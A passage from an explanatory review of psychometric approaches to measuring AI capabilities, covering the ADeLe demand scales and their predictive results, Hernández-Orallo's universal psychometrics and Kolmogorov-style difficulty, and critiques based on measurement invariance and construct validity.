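| Random forest without atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Random forest with only those three | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Random forest with the six most useful inputs | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |

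Logistic regression does only moderately worse than the full forest, so simple combinations of ratings capture much of the predictive information. It does less well for o1, with an AUROC of 0.61 on withheld benchmarks.

Removing atypicality, volume and guessability, which are not cognitive abilities, barely worsens the forest's predictions, though these three scales predict a good deal on their own. Zhou and colleagues take their predictive power as a sign that contamination, the bundling of many small problems into one item, and multiple-choice formats account for much of the success and failure on benchmarks. But atypicality and volume may partly reflect general difficulty, since both correlate highly with the cognitive ratings. That would also explain why removing them makes so little difference. An atypicality rating is only GPT-4o's judgement of how unusual an item is, so it cannot show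 that the item was in a model's training data.

The six most useful inputs are guessability, formal-science knowledge, logical reasoning, abstraction, identifying relevant information and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. These six predict performance on withheld benchmarks almost as well as all 19 inputs. The finer scales may still make failures easier to explain, but the prediction results are weak evidence that models have 18 distinct abilities.

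### What counts as unseen

The withheld tasks often resemble tasks in the training data. Fourteen of the 63 tasks are subjects within one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, so an assessor predicting answers to its physics questions could have trained on its chemistry questions, which have the same format. Withholding whole benchmarks is a harder test, but six of the 20 benchmarks come from a single collection of problems about time, so an assessor might be tested on one of them after training on others.

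All the items are text questions with answers that a grader can check. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers. They also removed more than a quarter of their initial 21,996 items, mostly because GPT-4o judged them faulty, subjective or ambiguous, or because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but people ask AI systems many ambiguous questions, and success on those may be harder to predict. The items also don't test agents that use tools or carry out long projects.

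The method also cannot predict how a future model will perform until someone runs that model on the battery, because each assessor is trained on one model's results. A reduced battery of 6,179 items produces nearly the same ability profiles at a lower cost.

Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to real jobs by profiling six AI systems and asking 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each capability mattered for their duties. Rating the demands of actual work tasks would have allowed a direct comparison with the systems' capabilities, but they say this is rarely feasible because most jobs have no suitable collection of tasks to rate. Their suitability scores therefore show which systems are strongest in the capabilities that matter most for a job, but not whether any system is good enough to do it. They recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot, but still running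 the pilot.

### Later uses of the scales

Other researchers have used the demand ratings to shorten benchmarks. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) group items with similar demands and test a model on one item from each group. They weight each answer by the size of its group, then combine the result with an estimate based on how the model's success falls as demands rise. On a collection of 28,659 items, a sample of about 72 predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a random sample. The advantage disappeared in larger samples, and with 2% of the items both methods had an error of 1.4 points. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed.

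Bean and colleagues also tried the method on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of extremely difficult questions, with six recent models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With a 1% sample, the method's error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random selection. This suggests that GPT-4o's ratings remain informative for questions beyond its own ability and for models much newer than o1. But the test included only six models, and forecasting a model's overall score from a sample of its answers is easier than predicting its success on particular items from a new benchmark.

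Success may also depend on more than ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. More ability should never hurt, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15, but a very cautious model might take the $10 and a reckless one might gamble on the $500.

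Romero-Alvarado and colleagues rate each item for the range of a propensity within which a model can succeed. They multiply two logistic curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper limit, so that the chance of success is highest in between. They then pushed models from six families towards or away from four propensities, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Combining propensities with abilities predicted success better than using either alone, and propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on withheld tasks. However, the experiment favoured propensities because the items were deliberately easy and the researchers had induced the propensities, so it is less clear how much propensities would add to predictions on ordinary benchmarks.

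Factor analysis, which Zhou and colleagues reject as too dependent on the models sampled, may also be able to predict better than it has so far. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors found in language models often reflect model size. In one earlier study, a factor labelled "comprehension" correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In Kearns's model, size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, and the model allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size. Kearns did not test it against the demand ratings, which Zhou and colleagues use to predict individual answers rather than scores on whole benchmarks.

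## Whether abilities defined in people can be measured in machines

Kyllonen starts from abilities that psychologists found in data on people. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Valencia and the University of Cambridge, was one of his co-authors on the general-scales paper and had worked for more than two decades on a different approach. He wanted to define abilities and difficulty so that the same measurements would apply to any subject, human or not. Critics of both approaches doubt that a human ability has any settled meaning in a machine.

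### Universal psychometrics

In *Universal psychometrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014) proposed a discipline for measuring cognitive abilities across what they call the machine kingdom. Hernández-Orallo (2017) says in the preface to *The Measure of All Minds* that this kingdom includes any interactive system, whether biological, artificial or hybrid, individual or collective, so a person, a dolphin, a chatbot and a swarm of robots would all belong to it. He wants to keep the tools of human and animal testing but rebuild them on computational foundations. He leaves open whether the structure of human abilities, including the general factor, extends beyond living things, whereas Kyllonen's chapter takes that structure as its starting point.

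The programme grew partly out of doubts about intelligence tests. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI developers to test their systems on a battery of them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied, in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, that a very simple program had already passed some. The program, a third-year undergraduate's project, had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It handled a few common question types, such as continuing the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, and its score assumed random guessing on the rest. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some tests, though it could do nothing else.

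Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that machines have no normative population, meaning a reference group to compare scores against. Testers can call an item hard if few people pass it, but the share of machines that pass it depends on which machines people choose to build. A programmer could write a program that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones.

They also found that a task's factor loading in people did not predict well whether machines could do it. Machines were good at arithmetic, which has a fairly low loading on the general factor, but they could also complete series, which has a very high loading. In 2012 machines still could not read the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs, which people read without thinking.

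This argument covers every possible machine. Language models are a much narrower group, and Zhuang and colleagues rely on the models' similarity when they apply one set of item parameters to many of them. But the mismatch in loadings is a more direct problem for Kyllonen, whose taxonomy is based on human correlations.

### Calculating difficulty without a reference group

If no population can determine how hard an item is, its difficulty has to be calculated from the item itself. Hernández-Orallo first tried this in the C-test, a set of series to complete that he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. Each series had a difficulty *k*, roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. The items ran from 7 to 14, because those below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were very hard. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on some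 IQ tests, although Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the experiment as amateur and note that scores on many other difficult tasks would probably correlate with IQ scores too.

Program length has two drawbacks as a measure of difficulty. No procedure can find the shortest program for every series, and a short program may take a very long time to run. Levin's Kt, a measure that Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) describe in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, avoids the first problem by counting running time as well:

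Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs *p* that produce *x*, of length(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*)

Length is measured in bits and time in computational steps. Suppose one program of 20 bits produces a series in 1,024 steps and another of 25 bits produces it in 16. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its time gives 30 and 29, so if no other program does better, Kt is 29. A blind search through the roughly 2²⁵ programs of 25 bits, running each for 16 steps, would take about 2²⁹ steps, or 540 million. Difficulty is then the logarithm of the search effort, which can be established without giving anyone the test.

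*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) extended the idea from series to tasks in general. In one such task, researchers showed a dolphin called Talon two boards of dots and rewarded it for choosing the one with fewer. The difficulty of this task would be the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable policy (a way of acting) and verify that it works.

The difficulty of a task depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Choosing the board with less ink would often give the right answer, so the task is easier if the tester tolerates some errors than if the tester insists on counting. Verification also takes effort, since an agent that guesses will be right ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Rewards and examples can guide the search, which makes the task easier than it would be with a blind search.

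The difficulty of a single item is even harder to judge. Sorting the letters "gabcdef" looks easier than sorting "gdaefcb", but a program could store the answer to either. Hernández-Orallo concludes that an item's difficulty only makes sense relative to a large set of similar items and the policies that could solve them.

The C-test also failed in practice as a test for machines. The 960-line program scored slightly better than people and solved some items with a high *k*. The calculation may have correctly measured how hard a blind search would be, but the programmer already knew what kinds of series to look for. There is also no practical way to find the shortest program that answers an ordinary English question about a patient's symptoms. The general scales can cover such questions because a rater only has to judge what the questions demand, but this gives up the mathematical definition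 of difficulty.

### From 14 abilities to the general scales

Hernández-Orallo had moved towards rubrics by 2021. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, his chapter in the same OECD volume as Kyllonen's, he recommends expert ratings as a practical option until better tests exist. He also presents 14 abilities that he and Karina Vold had published in 2019, after merging lists from human psychology, research on animal cognition and several areas of AI.

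The two chapters differ most in their criteria for treating two abilities as separate. Kyllonen looks at whether scores are correlated in people, so he considers a separate test of working memory redundant. Hernández-Orallo separates two abilities if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. He warns that a taxonomy based on people may combine quite different things "simply because they are correlated in the human species". His rule seems better suited to machines, but it could separate almost any two abilities, so it doesn't determine how many to list. He acknowledges a trade-off between keeping abilities distinct and keeping the list short.

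The table matches the 14 abilities with Kyllonen's six and with the general scales. The matches with Kyllonen's list are approximate.

| Hernández-Orallo's ability | Nearest in Kyllonen's list | Number of general scales |
|---|---|---|
| Memory processes | None | 0 |
| Sensorimotor interaction | None | 0 |
| Visual processing | Spatial ability, in part | 0 |
| Auditory processing | None | 0 |
| Attention and search | None | 1 |
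| Planning and acting | None | 0 |
| Comprehension and expression | Crystallised intelligence, idea production | 2 |
| Communication | Collaboration and communication | 0 |
| Emotion and self-control | Emotional intelligence | 0 |
| Navigation | Spatial ability | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Fluid intelligence | 1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Fluid intelligence | 2 |
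| Mind modelling and social interaction | Emotional intelligence, collaboration | 1 |
| Metacognition | None | 3 |

Songül Tolan and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, turned the 14 abilities into a rubric that recorded only whether a task needed each ability. They applied it to tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues adapted seven of the abilities, split some of them to make the 11 cognitive scales, and added seven other scales. They also replaced the yes-or-no judgement with levels. Some of the abilities they left out, such as auditory processing, do not apply to models that only handle text.

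The list of abilities and the aim of measuring without a reference population come from Hernández-Orallo's line of work. The ADeLe Team cites his 2017 book for the idea that a moderate number of abilities may appear in people, animals and machines. The graded levels and the characteristic curves, which plot success against difficulty, come from testing practice. Testers already used criterion-referenced scales, which describe what test-takers can do rather than how they compare with others. Kyllonen's own contribution to the paper can't be determined from this history.

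However, the team brought back a human reference group when it tied each level to a share of the world's population. Hernández-Orallo's chapter had recommended an intrinsic scale and treated human norms as a last resort. Romero and colleagues, who include him, argue that using human norms is not circular. They point out that the average human foot could serve as a unit of length, which people could then use to measure other objects. The analogy works for length because feet and tables both have it, but critics question whether people and language models both have "comprehension" in the same sense.

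### The objection from measurement invariance

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025, revised 2026), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that a human test is calibrated on a particular population. They compare using one on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. The designers of a human test choose items, collect answers from a sample of people and check that the answers reflect the intended construct. A language model is outside that population, so its answers may not reflect that construct. The construct may not apply to the model at all, since psychologists derived it from the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives.

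Their formal argument uses a model close to the one behind factor analysis:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on item *i*, ξ is the construct, λᵢ is the item's loading, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is random noise. Measurement invariance holds for a group *g* if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, once we know a test-taker's level of the construct, knowing the group should tell us nothing more about the likely scores. A weaker form requires only the loadings to be equal. If an item's loading were 0.60 in people and 0.25 in models, a one-unit rise in the construct would raise the expected score by 0.60 in one group and 0.25 in the other, so equal differences in score would not mean equal differences in the construct.

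One item in a personality test asks test-takers how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. It is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Sühr and colleagues report that in a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in answers. When they gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, with random variation in its answers, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item's loading on neuroticism was nearly the same, at 0.24.

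The experiment is weaker than the argument it illustrates. It tests personality, not cognitive ability, and uses a single model from 2023. It also compares differences between 470 people with differences between repeated answers from one model. One person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the human loadings either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that the test also failed to show invariance when they created variation in other ways, such as by telling the model to answer as different personas. Even without this experiment, anyone who interprets a model's score as a human trait has to show that the test works the same way in models, and the usual comparison of average scores does not show this.

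Hernández-Orallo's chapter had already raised the same objection, noting that human tests lack measurement invariance beyond people, and even beyond adults. He gave five other reasons for not using them on AI. One was that developers can build a system for a particular test, and another was that AI systems use very different resources from people. A third was that "AI" might be credited with solving two tasks when two separate systems had each solved one. This third reason is much weaker now, because a single language model can attempt all 20 benchmarks behind the general scales.

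Invariance may also fail between AI models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law could raise its average considerably. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that the training had increased the model's general intelligence.

Fauss (2025), a research scientist at ETS, raises related doubts in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* Testers can support the use of the SAT, an American college admission test, by showing that its scores predict success at college, but this evidence isn't available for language models because they don't attend college. A person who does well on an algebra test probably understands the laws of algebra, whereas it is still largely unclear whether a model has learned general laws. Fauss asks whether critical thinking is the same in people and in different types of AI, or whether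 each type of intelligence will need its own test. A critical thinking test for people may allow for poor literacy but assume that everyone can count. He suggests that it may be safer for a language model's test to assume literacy and allow for poor counting.

Testers could address Fauss's point about enrolment by choosing outcomes that matter for a model, such as whether its legal drafts contain errors. His question about constructs is harder to answer, and it applies to his colleague Kyllonen's proposal as much as to the use of school exams.

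### How far the replies go

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish the methods of psychometrics from the tests that psychologists built for people, and they reject simply transferring those tests to AI. For example, reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a model's answers. Processing speed is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more capable.

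Wang and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, would instead identify constructs that explain AI performance, design items to measure them, and check that the measurements are reliable and valid. Some constructs would need new definitions. Emotional intelligence in an AI system might cover recognising and responding to people's emotions, but not awareness of its own emotions. Other constructs, such as confabulation (producing false information without intending to deceive), might matter much more in machines than in people.

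For tests meant for both people and machines, they recommend checking for differential item functioning, which means comparing people and models with the same level of the construct to find items that are still harder for one group. This can reveal individual unsuitable items, but testers need to match the two groups first. If they match the groups on the rest of the test, they have to assume that most of its items already work the same way in both.

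The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sühr and colleagues also want to use psychometric methods to build tests for AI. They call for a framework that would stay valid without a defined population of models, because the field changes so quickly. The general scales attempt something like this, since they use neither human factor loadings nor other models' results. Predicting which items a model will solve doesn't require showing that its abilities are the same as a person's.

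The objection applies again when someone reads the profile as a description of abilities. The rubrics use human concepts such as critical thinking and mind modelling, and a rating reflects what people would think an item requires. Zhou and colleagues chose such concepts because they want explanations that people can understand. But a model may solve an item in another way, perhaps by recalling a similar one. Its level for mind modelling would then show how well it does on items that seem to require mind modelling, without necessarily showing that it models minds.

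Human judgements of difficulty are still useful for testing machines. Romero and colleagues argue that people and AI systems tend to make errors on the same items when there is a good measure of difficulty, and cite a study of simple tasks including addition and anagrams. This overlap in errors helps explain why human difficulty ratings can predict a model's answers. It is weaker evidence that people and models share an ability, because a longer sum gives almost any method more chances to go wrong.

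Successful prediction also doesn't show that these particular abilities are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues would treat two scales as redundant only if nobody could construct an item high on one and low on the other. Most correlations between their scales are low or moderate, which suggests that the scales describe different features of items, but AI models could still rely on the same ability for several scales. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of taxonomy is "not that relevant" as long as researchers build predictive models from it. If several taxonomies would predict about equally well, prediction gives little reason to prefer one as an account of what is inside an AI model.

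A single level can also hide differences between subjects. The scale for applied-science knowledge covers medicine, law, education, business and most engineering, so a model trained heavily on law might reach a high level and still be poor at medicine. This is the MMLU problem in a smaller form. The scale would still be useful for models trained on a broad range of subjects, but someone choosing a medical assistant would need a narrower measure.

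Experiments could provide stronger evidence than ratings or correlations. Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition of validity that requires an attribute to exist and changes in it to cause changes in the test score. They point out that AI researchers can alter a model's training or context, which is much harder to do with people. For example, researchers could train a model on logic alone and see whether it improved on items that demand much logic but not on those that mainly require knowledge. Such a result would support treating logical reasoning as an ability of the model, while a general improvement would count against treating it as a separate ability.

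### The human precedent

Psychometrics is appealing partly because of its record with people. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive ability predicts school grades and that personality predicts outcomes such as job satisfaction. They suggest that an AI system with excellent communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving could be trusted to perform well as a medical assistant, even in kinds of practice that do not exist yet.

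General intelligence tests predict people's overall job performance less than half as well as textbooks commonly state, according to a synthesis published in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*. The synthesis combined more than 200 recent samples with over 109,000 workers, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*.

The human evidence now gives less reason than before to expect an ability profile to predict how well a job is done. This does not affect the high correlations between cognitive tests, on which Kyllonen bases his argument about transfer. The predictions made with the general scales are closer to those correlations than to predictions of job performance, because they go from one set of test items to another. Doing a job well is a different kind of outcome, so the case for Wang and colleagues' medical assistant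 would have to come from trials of the system in medical work.
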